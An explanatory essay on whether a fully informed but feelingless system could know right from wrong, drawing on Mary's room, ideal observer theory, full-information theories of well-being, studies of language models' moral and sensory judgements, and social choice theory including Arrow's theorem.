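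Semler replies that the blind woman can learn that blue calms people, and a neuroscientist can teach her how. She might even guess that red suggests anger because fire and blood are red. Semler adds that even Mary seems to have the concept of red before she leaves her room, since she can think and reason about it. It seems much too strict to say that the blind woman lacks the concept altogether because she can't make a few inferences.

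Rodogno could answer that using "wrong" correctly means knowing when people should feel guilty, not just when they do. Some people feel guilty about surviving an accident that killed their friends, though they did nothing wrong. The system knows exactly who feels guilty and what would happen if they stopped, but it also needs a standard for whose guilt is deserved. It isn't clear that feeling guilt would give the system that standard, since the survivors feel guilty too.

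### A robot that feels nothing

Semler imagines philosophers and computer scientists trying to build a robot that is a moral agent, one that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. They can give it any capacity except consciousness. She argues that they could succeed, because none of the four capacities that seem most likely to require consciousness actually requires it.

The robot has to be able to act. On the standard theory, an action is intentional if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich partly because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any craving for it. Some theories define desire by pleasure. Semler objects that if getting what one wants causes the pleasure, the pleasure can't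 be the desire, because causes are separate from their effects. This objection doesn't rule out the view that a desire is a disposition to feel pleasure, and on that view a robot that could never feel pleasure would have no desires.

The robot also needs moral concepts. Semler thinks that having a concept roughly means using it accurately, though this may require quite sophisticated use. Someone who has never touched sandpaper can still know that it is rough. She distinguishes the first-person concept of pain, which includes how pain feels, from the third-person concept that people use when they think about someone else's pain. A robot with only the third-person concept could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations and how to fulfil them.

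Next, it must respond to moral reasons. Aleks can take a quick path home and injure a bystander, or take a slower path and hurt nobody. To respond properly, he has to notice the bystander, count the injury against the quick path and take the slower one. He must also be able to choose differently if the facts change. A robot could do all of this without feeling anything. Semler accepts that feelings help people notice moral problems and react in time, but feelings can also mislead them. She mentions the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who claimed that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they feel no fear or frustration.

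Finally, the robot should understand why an act is right or wrong, not just follow a rulebook. Semler borrows a list of reasoning abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. A person who understands why a certain lie was wrong can follow someone else's explanation, explain it in her own words and work out what to say about a slightly different case.

Many people will feel that this sort of understanding is hollow. Semler answers that people constantly have to think beyond their own feelings. Mel has been sad, but that doesn't mean she understands depression, and a depressed friend could fairly complain if she claimed to. Nobody knows what suffering is like for an octopus, yet people can understand why it would be wrong to make one suffer. Semler thinks that in both cases, understanding doesn't come from comparing the other's feelings with one's own.

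But Mel has felt something, and so has everyone who worries about octopuses. Véliz could say that a little experience allows people to understand the rest. Semler concedes that her claim is partly speculative, because no existing being has moral understanding without experience. She asks her opponents to explain why having felt something bad would help anyone understand morality in general, and why knowing that pain is bad would not be enough.

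Semler makes a good case that a being without feelings could judge well about pain if it knew that pain was bad. But the fully informed system doesn't start with that knowledge, because the complete record contains only non-moral facts, and "pain is bad" is not one of them. Semler lists it among the things that a robot with the third-person concept will know. She is describing what a moral agent can be like, so she doesn't need to explain how the robot found out, and its designers could have told it. Sinhababu is trying to explain how anyone comes to know that pain is bad, and Semler's argument doesn't show that the robot could discover this alone.

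### A burned child

Suppose a nurse has to change the dressings on a child's burns. She can do it in five minutes, which hurts a great deal, or in twenty, which hurts less. She tells the system that the child's pain is bad and asks which method would be less bad for him.

Semler would expect a useful answer. The system knows how the child would rate every minute of each method, how much he would dread the next session and how well he would sleep. A nurse who had once been burned would know what burns feel like, but she could only guess at these things.

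Véliz would say that the system doesn't understand what it is comparing. Suppose the child would rate the fast method at 8 out of 10 throughout and the slow one at 3. The system could multiply each rating by the number of minutes:

Fast: 5 × 8 = 40

Slow: 20 × 3 = 60

The fast method then looks better. But multiplying assumes that a pain of 8 is exactly twice as bad as a pain of 4, and severe pain may be much worse than that. If the badness of a pain grew with the square of its rating, the totals would be:

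Fast: 5 × 64 = 320

Slow: 20 × 9 = 180

Now the slow method looks better. The system cannot work out from the ratings alone which calculation to use. One could reply that anyone who had felt both pains would know how they compare, and this seems to me the best reason to think that experience helps with judgement.

The system can still draw on the recorded opinions of everyone who has had burns dressed both ways, and these people might agree. If they didn't, it would be hard to know whom to trust, because people who have felt two pains can still compare them badly. In 1993 Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues asked students to keep a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another trial, the same students kept a hand in equally cold water for a minute, then kept it there for another half minute while the water warmed slightly but remained painful. Asked which trial they would repeat, about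 two thirds chose the longer one.

Those students had felt both trials and picked the one with more pain, apparently because it ended better. They may have made a mistake, or a good ending may be worth half a minute of discomfort. The system would know how the water felt to them at every moment, as far as ratings can convey it, and how they remembered it afterwards. It would still need someone to say whether the moments or the memory should count for more, but the students would need that too, so the system isn't missing something they have.

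### Whether God knows how suffering feels

Theologians face a version of Mary's problem, because God is supposed to know everything. The American philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that an all-knowing God must have what she calls omnisubjectivity, meaning a perfect grasp of every conscious state of every creature from that creature's own point of view. Otherwise, Mary would learn something God didn't know when she saw her first tomato.

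Zagzebski compares this to empathy. A woman who imagines her friend's grief has something like a copy of it in her own mind, but she knows that the grief isn't hers. God's copies would be complete and perfectly accurate. This helps Zagzebski answer the objection that God would have to enjoy cruelty to know how a torturer feels, since God could represent the torturer's pleasure from the inside without approving of it or enjoying the torture. The victim is a harder case, because a perfect copy of agony would presumably hurt, and many traditional theologians have held that God cannot suffer.

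A believer can avoid the difficulty by defining omniscience as knowledge of every true proposition. If Lewis was right that Mary gains only an ability, a God who had never felt pain could still know every fact about it. But that God would lack an ability that anyone who has felt pain has, and believers may find this almost as hard to accept.

If Zagzebski is right, nothing could know everything without feeling anything, and the fully informed system counts as fully informed only because its record is limited to facts that people can state. But knowing how everyone feels would not obviously tell God what is right. A God who grasped the victim's agony from the inside would grasp the torturer's delight just as accurately, and would need to know something more to side with the victim. Sinhababu, for example, would count the torturer's pleasure as good in itself, and could condemn the torture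 only because the agony outweighed it.

### People who have never felt pain

No human being lacks all feeling, but people with congenital insensitivity to pain have been unable to feel physical pain since birth, whatever happens to their bodies. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview* (Schon, Parker and Woods, 2018) describes the condition as extremely rare. People who have it are the closest real counterparts to the doctor before she touched the stove.

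Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, tested how well people who cannot feel pain judge the pain of others. The blogger Neurocritic (2006), in *Misery and Empathy*, reports that twelve patients took part, along with a large group of people who could feel pain. Both groups rated, from 1 to 10, how much imaginary events would hurt, such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. They also judged pain from facial expressions and watched videos of accidents, including a skateboarder landing on his back and a gymnast falling from a bar, in which nobody's face was visible and nobody cried out.

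The patients rated the imaginary events much as other people did, and they were about as ready to see pain in a face. But their ratings of the videos were significantly lower and varied more, and they found the videos less unpleasant to watch. Among the patients, those with more emotional empathy gave higher ratings to both the faces and the accidents. Danziger and his colleagues found no such link in the other group. They concluded that people don't need normal experience of pain to recognise it in others or to feel empathy, but that without it they may greatly underestimate pain when nobody shows any sign of it.

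These results concern how well people judge pain, and they partly support both Semler and Véliz. The patients had presumably learned from other people that drilling teeth hurts, and Semler's third-person concept was enough for that. They did less well when they had to estimate pain from the accident alone, as Véliz might have expected. The fully informed system would not have to estimate, because its record includes how much the fall hurt the gymnast. The study had only twelve patients, so it could have missed a modest difference in the ratings of imaginary events.

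Nobody asked the patients whether pain was bad, and rating the pain of a mosquito bite correctly doesn't show that they knew what a bite feels like. The study is also limited evidence about a being with no feelings at all, because the patients' condition affects the nerves that carry pain signals from the body and doesn't stop them from being sad, frightened or delighted. They seem to meet Véliz's requirement that moral agents have some sense of good and bad feelings.

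In 2009 Danziger and two other colleagues used brain scans to see how people with the condition respond to someone else's pain. According to *Walking a fine line*, a review of research on empathy in doctors, seeing someone in pain activated the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex both in the patients and in people without the condition. These regions are also active when most people are in pain themselves, so a person's brain can respond to someone else's injury even if that person has never had an injury that hurt.

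The British Psychological Society reports that, only among the patients, higher scores on an empathy questionnaire went with more activity in midline brain regions that help people take another person's perspective. Danziger and his colleagues suggested that the patients were working out how the other person felt, to make up for being unable to simulate the pain. That would be an example of Semler's alternative route to moral information, but the same regions are involved in many other tasks, and a correlation can't show what the patients were doing.

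### Learning about the senses from text

A language model trained only on text has never touched sandpaper or been burned, so researchers can use it to test how much language conveys about what people know through their senses. In a 2025 study of this kind in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared human ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from four models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The human ratings came from two earlier surveys of 829 and 3,500 people.

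Some of the scales measured qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Others measured how strongly people experience it through senses such as sight, touch and smell, or how much they use body parts such as the hands and feet when dealing with it. The models' ratings were closest to people's on the scales unrelated to the senses or movement, less close on the senses, and least close on movement. GPT-4 and Gemini, whose training had included images, came closer to people's ratings on scales related to vision. Companies have since replaced all four models, and newer ones may do better.

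Text can contain more information about the senses than these results suggest. In 2024 Raja Marjieh and colleagues reported that GPT models could predict how similar people would find pairs of colours, musical pitches and tastes. The models' answers about colour reproduced the colour wheel, with red next to both orange and purple.

Both studies are about whether a system can describe and judge things as people do. Agreement about pleasantness is the result most relevant to ethics, because it suggests that a model can learn from text which things people like and dislike. This agreement doesn't show that the model knows any of them are good or bad, since a model that rates "torture" as extremely unpleasant may have learned only how people write about torture.

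The disagreements don't show that judging well takes experience, either. The models improved on vision when their training included pictures, though nobody has shown that a picture gives them an experience like Mary's first sight of a tomato. Their errors could therefore come from missing information, which the fully informed system has. It would never be wrong about how people use their feet, but its perfect ratings wouldn't answer Jackson's question, because Mary could have rated colours perfectly from inside her room.

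## What a fully informed judge would still need

Some moral theories define right and wrong by the reactions of a judge who knows all the facts. In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act wrong means saying that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, roughly with disapproval. An ideal observer is an imagined judge who is fully informed and impartial. Firth gave this judge six traits, and knowing the facts is only one of them. He did not claim that such a judge exists, and he said that any plausible description of one would be "a partial description of God". In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe quotes this remark and complains that Firth's judge is too remote from human beings.

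| Firth's trait | Does the fully informed system have it? |
|---|---|
| Knows every non-moral fact | Yes |
| Can vividly imagine everything it knows about | No, because it has no experience |
| Disinterested | Yes, but only because it wants nothing |
| Dispassionate | Yes, but only because it feels nothing |
| Consistent in its reactions | It has no reactions |
| Otherwise a normal human being | No |

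A disinterested judge has no interests tied to a particular person or thing, so he would not favour a school because his own son went there. A dispassionate judge has no emotions of that kind, such as jealousy or personal hatred. The system meets both conditions only because it has no interests or emotions at all. It clearly lacks two other traits, which would restore much of what was removed in the thought experiment. Vivid imagination would give it something like experience, and being otherwise normal would give it ordinary human wants and feelings.

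Firth ruled out only emotions about particular individuals, so his ideal observer can still feel horror at cruelty, whoever the victim is. Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, argues against a dispassionate judge that Jonathan Harrison had proposed, partly because passion motivates people to act. According to Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, the American philosopher Richard Brandt thought it a merit of ideal observer theory that it explains why people's sympathies play a part in moral thinking.

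Brandt was less sure that all ideal observers would agree. He had studied the ethics of the Hopi people of Arizona, whose children sometimes tied strings to birds and played with them so roughly that the birds died. Most Americans would have called this cruel. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain the difference, such as a belief that birds feel no pain or go to a better life, but he didn't find one. If there was none, the two groups, both made up of normal human beings, might still disagree even if they knew all the facts.

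Under Firth's definition, an act is wrong only if every ideal observer would condemn it, and right only if every ideal observer would approve of it. If one observer condemned the game with the birds and another approved of it, the game would be neither wrong nor right in Firth's sense. Ben-Moshe cites Thomas Carson's suggestion that the observers might agree about some issues and not others, so that only some moral questions would have the same answer for everyone.

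One could try to secure agreement by requiring more traits. Campbell (2018) requires the observer to be benevolent, which might rule out a judge who doesn't mind what happens to the birds. But two benevolent judges could still disagree about who should eat first in a famine. Choosing the traits also involves moral judgement. Kawall (2013), in *Ideal Observer Theories*, says philosophers pick traits that would remove common flaws in people's reactions, such as ignorance and bias. Nearly everyone agrees that a false belief is a flaw, but people disagree about whether it is a flaw for a mother to care more about her own children than about strangers.

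David Enoch asks why the judge needs special traits. A traveller keeps his watch charged so that it shows the correct time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery could never make the watch wrong. Similarly, it makes sense to look for a well-informed judge if he detects wrongness that is already there. But if his reaction makes an act wrong, we need another explanation of why an informed reaction counts and an ignorant one doesn't.

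The eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith suggested that people grow up judging one another and learn to see themselves through other people's eyes. In his account, they soon find that real onlookers may be ignorant or have something to gain. Because they want to deserve praise and not just receive it, they imagine a bystander who is fair and knows the facts. Ben-Moshe builds a more modest theory on this impartial spectator, since ordinary people can construct him from their own dealings with each other.

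A spectator constructed in a society of slave-owners might judge fairly between owners but never consider the slaves. Ben-Moshe answers that a universal spectator, who represents no particular society, would consider everyone the act affects. The fully informed system could work out either spectator's verdict, but it has no wish to deserve praise, so it would have no reason of its own to prefer the universal spectator.

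The system could know how an ideal observer would react without being one. Kawall points out that people can predict how a bat will behave without having a bat's sonar. He is arguing that ordinary people can usually guess an ideal observer's reactions to torture or theft, but his point applies even better to a system that knows all of psychology. However, there may be no fact about how an ideal observer would react. No normal human being has ever known what everyone in a famine was feeling, and perhaps nothing in human nature determines whether someone who knew this would become kinder or go mad. Even if there is such a fact, the system would have to learn from someone else that these reactions decide what is right.

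### What a better-informed person would want

In 1986 the American philosopher Peter Railton used a similar device to explain what is good for a particular person. The simplest theory is that something is good for her if she wants it. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) explains why this has some appeal. If a person's good had nothing to do with her motives, it would be hard to see why she should care about it. But people often want things that turn out badly. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible.

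Railton's example was Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. On Railton's theory, something is good for Lonnie if a fully and vividly informed version of him who made no mistakes in reasoning would want the real Lonnie to want it. The informed Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to want water.

A person's fully informed self has to choose for the real person, not for himself. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) describes a labourer with little education whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving theorems. That self might love to spend the evening on a hard proof, but we can learn hardly anything from that about how the labourer should spend his own evening.

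Shemmer also points out that being informed and rational doesn't make an adviser kind. An informed self might want a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for the real person. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because being benevolent towards someone means trying to promote what is good for him, which is what the theory was supposed to define. The fully informed system is even less suited to the role, because it wants nothing for anyone. It could still report what the informed Lonnie would want, if he would want something definite.

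Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. Suppose a woman could become either a nun or a jazz singer. Her informed self has to know what each life would be like, and if descriptions can't convey this, she has to live both. But a nun who remembers ten years in nightclubs doesn't have the same life as a nun who has never been inside one. The informed self could instead forget each life before beginning the next and get all her memories back at the end. She would then have to combine the judgements of a nun and a singer, who may each have thought the other's life wasted. Gwern Branwen sets out these possibilities in *Against utilitarianism*, a post on LessWrong. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limitations the theory removes are part of what enables people to value things as they do.

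Rosati (1995) argued that no adviser could be psychologically flexible enough. Norlin (1995), in a review of the paper, explains that choosing a life changes what a person likes, whereas choosing liquorice ice cream over peach does not. Someone who chooses a life of sympathetic attention to others will develop feelings that she would have suppressed in a life of determined insensitivity. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to change so completely from one to the other that she might have no personality left with which to prefer either.

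Rosati also doubted that people would care what their informed selves wanted. If a woman hates chocolate, the fact that an imaginary version of her adores it gives her no reason to order chocolate pie. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that people's ideals about what sort of person to be are already part of what motivates them. This seems right about someone who wants to become more sympathetic, but it doesn't explain why a man without that ideal would care what his informed self wanted.

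Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that her arguments don't apply to theories that require the adviser to know only as much as the person is capable of knowing. Branwen replies to Sobel that people compare lives imperfectly all the time, so an adviser who occasionally made mistakes could still be useful. As one of his readers says, a day with a good book is better than a day with angry baboons, and nobody needs to live through both to know it. These replies defend the theory for many ordinary choices, but they don't settle the disagreement between the nun and the singer, which may not involve a mistake.

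The fully informed system avoids some of Sobel's difficulties because it can know how each life would go without living it or having its personality changed. It knows that the woman would be glad of her choice whether she became a nun or a singer. But it has no preference between the two lives, and the woman doesn't have one yet. It could apply a rule, such as choosing the life that would satisfy her more on average, but a nun might deny that satisfaction is the point.

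### Judging a particular case

Practical wisdom is Aristotle's term for the ability to see what to do in particular circumstances. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that someone who knows that light meats are healthy, but not which meats are light, will not make anybody well, and that someone who knows only that chicken is healthy will do better. He also says that young people can be good at geometry but are rarely wise about how to act, because they haven't lived long enough to become familiar with particular cases. The fully informed system has neither problem, because it knows which meats are light and knows every case there has ever been.

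But Aristotle thought practical wisdom takes more than familiarity. He distinguished it from cleverness, which is skill at reaching any goal, good or bad. Cleverness becomes practical wisdom only in a person whose character makes him aim at good things. Given a goal, the system would be the cleverest thing in the world, but it might still not be wise by Aristotle's standard.

McDowell, drawing on Aristotle, argued that no set of rules captures what a good person sees. However carefully someone wrote down the requirements of kindness, he thought, following them mechanically would sometimes seem wrong even to the person who wrote them. A rule against telling painful truths works well at parties, but doctors sometimes have to break it, and an exception for doctors wouldn't cover a friend who has noticed a lump.

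Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, raises a similar worry about programming moral principles into machines. Even if engineers agreed that a machine must prevent harm and keep its promises, they would still need to know what counts as harm in a given case and when circumstances have changed so much that a promise no longer binds. He mentions the philosopher W. D. Ross, who listed several basic duties but thought no strict rule determines which matters more when they conflict.

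Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against views like McDowell's by pointing out that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. It is hard to see how people could do this if right acts had nothing in common that a learner could pick up. The pattern might be too complicated to set out in a book, but the fully informed system could predict people's verdicts without a general rule, as it could with "cruel". It would still need to know whose verdicts to use. McDowell would tell it to use a good person's, but the complete record doesn't identify the good people, because it contains only non-moral facts.

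### Being told and understanding

Engineers could tell the system the answers. Alison Hills, whose list of reasoning abilities Semler borrowed for her robot, doubts that this would be enough even for a person. In one of her examples, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral questions. A reliable friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes him. Hills accepts that Eleanor might then know it is wrong. But if Eleanor doesn't understand why, she won't be able to work out whether it is also wrong to eat oysters or a deer that died in a road accident.

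Hills also thinks that a person who acts well on someone else's word deserves less credit than one who sees the reasons for herself. Paulina Sliwa defends moral advice. If a man knows he is too angry to judge what he owes his brother, most people would think him wise to ask a friend. Hills and Sliwa may both be right, since advice can be the best way to avoid a mistake even if it is not a good substitute for understanding.

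If the system had only a list of forbidden acts, it would be in Eleanor's position, at least until it found out what the acts had in common. If a nurse told it that pain is bad, it could explain why a particular operation was wrong and apply the same explanation to a slightly different patient, which is most of what Hills requires. It still couldn't explain why pain is bad. Most people can't either, though many would say they don't need an explanation because they have felt pain.

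### Options on a par

A judge who understood every consideration might still find that they didn't settle the choice. The American philosopher Ruth Chang argues that this is common and doesn't always result from ignorance. Take a student who has to choose between law and philosophy. After long thought, she judges that neither career is better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would make law the better choice. But she may reasonably feel that an extra £1,000 a year doesn't settle it. Writing *L* for law, *L⁺* for law with the extra money, and *P* for philosophy, the argument is:

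1. *L⁺* is better than *L*.
2. If *L* and *P* were equal, *L⁺* would be better than *P*.
3. *L⁺* is not better than *P*.
4. So *L* and *P* are not equal.

Many philosophers conclude that the student can't compare the two careers at all. Chang argues against this in "The Possibility of Parity" (2002). Mozart was plainly more creative than a terrible painter. Chang imagines a series of painters that starts with the terrible one and ends with Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the last. She thinks such a small improvement can't turn a painter we can compare with Mozart into one we can't, so Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. Since neither is more creative and they aren't exactly equal, she says they are on a par.

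Chang's series of painters resembles an old puzzle about a heap of sand. If removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, then even the last grain is a heap. It isn't, so that reasoning must go wrong somewhere, and Chang has to explain why hers doesn't go wrong in the same way. John Broome thinks it is often just vague which option is better, as it is vague whether some men are bald. On either view, learning more facts wouldn't make one career better than the other.

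According to Chang, a person can settle such a choice by committing herself to one option. If the student puts her will behind philosophy, she gives herself a reason to pursue it that she didn't have before, and that an equally talented friend may not have. The fully informed system has no will, so it can't do this. It could toss a coin, which is a good way to choose between two toasters, but Chang would say that a student who chose her career that way had drifted into it. Sceptics may think that committing oneself just means acquiring a strong preference. If so, the system needs only a goal, which it was already missing.

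The hospital with a single dose may face a choice of this kind. If the younger patient would live 41 more years instead of 40, few people would think this settled the matter, so perhaps the two patients are on a par. The hospital could commit itself to treating whoever arrives first and become a place where people trust the queue. The system could predict the effects of that policy, but the doctors would have to adopt it.

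### Learning ethics from examples

Railton thinks machines could acquire ethical skill without anyone writing rules for them, because children do. Language models have learned a good deal of grammar from text, and he suggests that both children and machines could learn ethics in a similar way, by trying to predict what people will do. By nine months, infants can infer people's goals from their behaviour. In their second year, they will help a stranger finish a task without encouragement or reward. Three- and four-year-olds resist rules they think are harmful or unfair, even when the rules come from adults in authority.

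He supports this with informal polls of his students at the University of Michigan. In each case he gives them, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless somebody acts, and acting will kill one other person.

| Case | How the five survive | Students who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | Someone diverts the trolley onto a track where it kills one worker | About 80% |
| Footbridge | Someone pushes a large man off a bridge into its path | About 25% |
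| Beckon | Someone beckons to a large man, who steps in front of it | 30–40% |
| Wave | Someone waves the five off the track, and another man steps onto it | 70–90% |

Most students object to Beckon even though nobody touches the man, which counts against some psychologists' explanation of the reaction to Footbridge as an automatic dislike of killing with one's own muscles. Railton also asked the students whether they would trust a room-mate less after learning that he had done one of these things. Most said they would if he had pushed the man or beckoned to him, and most said that using the switch or waving would make no difference. Railton suggests that the students were imagining what kind of person would do such a thing. If so, people's seemingly unteachable moral sense may depend partly on an ordinary skill at understanding character, which a machine could learn. He admits that classroom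 polls are only suggestive.

Another of his polls shows a problem with learning from people's opinions. He asked whether engineers should program a self-driving car to hit a wall, killing its passenger, to save five pedestrians. Over several years, the share of students who approved rose from 35 to 65 per cent. A machine trained on the earlier classes' answers would give the opposite verdict to one trained on the later classes' answers, and neither set of answers shows which verdict is right.

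Railton's learners also start with curiosity and a readiness to trust and cooperate until they have reason not to. He says a machine could model other people's feelings without sharing them, but would also have to give their goals weight for their own sake. The fully informed system doesn't need curiosity, because it has nothing left to learn, but it gives no weight to anyone's goals. Learning to predict people wouldn't change that, since a good con artist can predict them too. Railton replies that con artists live off communities that more cooperative people maintain, and that such communities learn more in the long run. That gives a machine a reason to cooperate only if it still has something to learn.

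### Tests of language models

In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues tested the moral judgement of OpenAI's GPT-4o by asking it for advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, an advice column that the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah writes for the *New York Times*. About 900 Americans rated the advice and, on average, found the model's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

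The model's result is impressive, but the study measured what readers thought of the advice, not whether it was good. Readers may reward a sympathetic tone or a tidy explanation. A model that had learned how good advice usually sounds could score well even if, like Eleanor, it couldn't handle an unfamiliar case.

Firth's observer also has to be consistent, and the models of that period did badly at this. Vanessa Cheung and two colleagues reported in 2025 that the models they tested were more likely than people to recommend doing nothing. Most were also biased towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded a question without changing the dilemma.

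Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Nature* in 2026 that researchers should test whether models give acceptable answers for the right reasons. They suggested, among other things, using cases that people have rarely written about, such as a man donating sperm so that his son can have a child. A model could sensibly raise the effects on the family of the same man being the child's genetic father and its grandfather. If it objected to incest, it would be reacting to a superficial likeness. Such cases test understanding better than familiar dilemmas do, but passing the test wouldn't show that the model's moral starting points were correct.

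Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, criticises much of this research for assuming that moral mistakes come from a lack of information. On that assumption, an ideal model would simulate a perfectly ethical person, and developers could approach it by adding data. Dai doubts that such a person could exist. She also doubts that we can predict how a model would handle anything else from its answer to one test question, about dropping a cinder block on a teenager to prevent an explosion.

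Judges have to apply general rules to particular people, so legal cases are a useful comparison. In an earlier experiment, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 31 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war-crimes case. They varied whether a precedent supported the conviction and whether the defendant was sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rate at which they upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants. None of the judges mentioned the defendant's character in their written reasons.

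Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the same case to GPT-4o in 2025. The model followed the precedent and ignored the sympathetic details, much as law students had done. They changed its instructions to try to make it decide more like the judges, with little success. Their 2026 follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism*, used a case in which 61 federal judges had decided which state's law applied to an accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, whereas the judges did so about half the time.

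The experiments alone don't show whether the judges were biased or had a practical wisdom that the models lacked. A judge who is lenient to a likeable war criminal has probably made a mistake, but a judge who bends a rule to avoid an unjust result may have understood the case better than one who applies it. To decide which happened, we would need a view about when judges should depart from the law. The studies also used only one case each, and companies have since replaced both models.

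These models differ greatly from the fully informed system because they lack a great many facts and start with moral guidance that it doesn't have. That guidance comes from text in which people praise kindness and condemn cruelty, and from people's ratings of the models' answers. The complete record includes the same text and ratings, but the system has not been trained to give the answers that people approve of. When GPT-4o advises a letter-writer to apologise to her sister, its advice depends on moral views that people supplied. To find out what a model could learn from non-moral facts alone, engineers would have to remove every moral judgement from the training text and never reward the model for giving good advice. A model trained this way might not understand the question of whether the woman ought to apologise.

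## Governing with complete information

A government has to choose policies for millions of people whose interests conflict. Even if it could use the fully informed system to learn how any policy would affect every citizen, it would still have to decide whose gains should come first, like the hospital with a single dose of medicine.

Take a country with three citizens, Ann, Ben and Cara, and three possible policies. The numbers measure how well each person's life would go.

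| Policy | Ann | Ben | Cara | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 1 | 19 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 20 | 24 | 2 |

If the citizens vote, A wins, because Ann and Ben prefer it to both of the others. A government that wanted the worst-off person to do as well as possible would choose B, and one that wanted the largest total would choose C. These are three aggregation rules, which turn many people's interests or preferences into one ranking of policies. All three use the same forecasts, so better forecasts wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

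A government could look for a compromise by giving extra weight to people who are badly off. It might add up the square roots of the numbers, so that raising one person from 1 to 4 counts as much as raising someone else from 4 to 9. The totals are then 7.0 for A, 6.7 for B and 7.3 for C, so C still wins. If the government instead multiplies the three numbers together, which favours the badly off more strongly, it gets 81, 125 and 80, and B wins. The result depends on how much extra weight the badly off get, and someone has to decide how much is fair.

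### What the numbers assume

Voting requires only that each person can rank the policies. To help the worst-off or seek the largest total, a government must also compare one person's welfare with another's. If we divide all Cara's numbers by ten, she gets 0.1, 0.5 and 2. These figures describe her own situation just as well as before, since she still likes C best and the step from B to C is still almost four times the step from A to B. But A now has the largest total, and C is now best for the worst-off. Of the three original rules, only the vote gives the same result. Multiplying people's numbers together still favours B, but that rule depends on what counts as zero for each person. If we instead added ten to each of Cara's original numbers, it would favour A.

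In the 1930s the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that comparisons of different people's happiness had no scientific basis, because "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". If the problem is only that observers can't find out how happy other people are, the fully informed system can still make these comparisons. But if there is no fact about whether Cara is happier than Ann, the complete record can't include one, and two of the three rules can't be applied.

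*The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), the Nobel lecture of the Indian economist Amartya Sen, takes a position between these extremes, arguing that rough comparisons of people's gains and losses are often enough for a decision. For example, hardly anyone doubts that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, though nobody can put an exact figure on either.

Sen also asks what the numbers should measure. A labourer who has been poor and exploited all her life may learn to want little and to enjoy small things, so a measure of pleasure or satisfied desire could give her a high score, while a measure of income would give her a low one. Sen prefers to measure what people are able to do and be, which takes into account that a disabled person may need more money than others to live equally well. The system could fill in the table for each measure, but the government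 would have to choose one before it could say who was worst off.

### Arrow's theorem

The American economist Kenneth Arrow agreed with Robbins about comparisons, and in 1951 he showed how little a government can do with people's rankings alone. Suppose Ann ranks three policies A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cara ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever policy the government chooses, two of the three people prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this problem in 1785.

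Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists the conditions he thought a good rule should meet:

1. Unrestricted domain: it works whatever rankings people have.
2. Social ordering: it always produces a consistent ranking of the options, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
3. Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the social ranking puts that option higher.
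4. Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose preferences the social ranking always follows, whatever everyone else wants.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how it ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that if there are at least two people and more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions.

Many voting systems fail the last one. Suppose five people each give 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their third. Three of them rank the options A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A, so B beats A by 7 points to 6. If those two move A from third to second, A beats B by 8 points to 7, even though nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B.

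Arrow called his conditions value judgements, so a government that gave one up would not be making a factual mistake. It might also think the system had made the first condition, that the rule must handle any rankings, unnecessary. Arrow included that condition because a government usually has to adopt its rule before it knows what people want, but the system already has that information. With the preferences in the original table, for example, majority voting ranks the policies in the order A, B, C, without a cycle.

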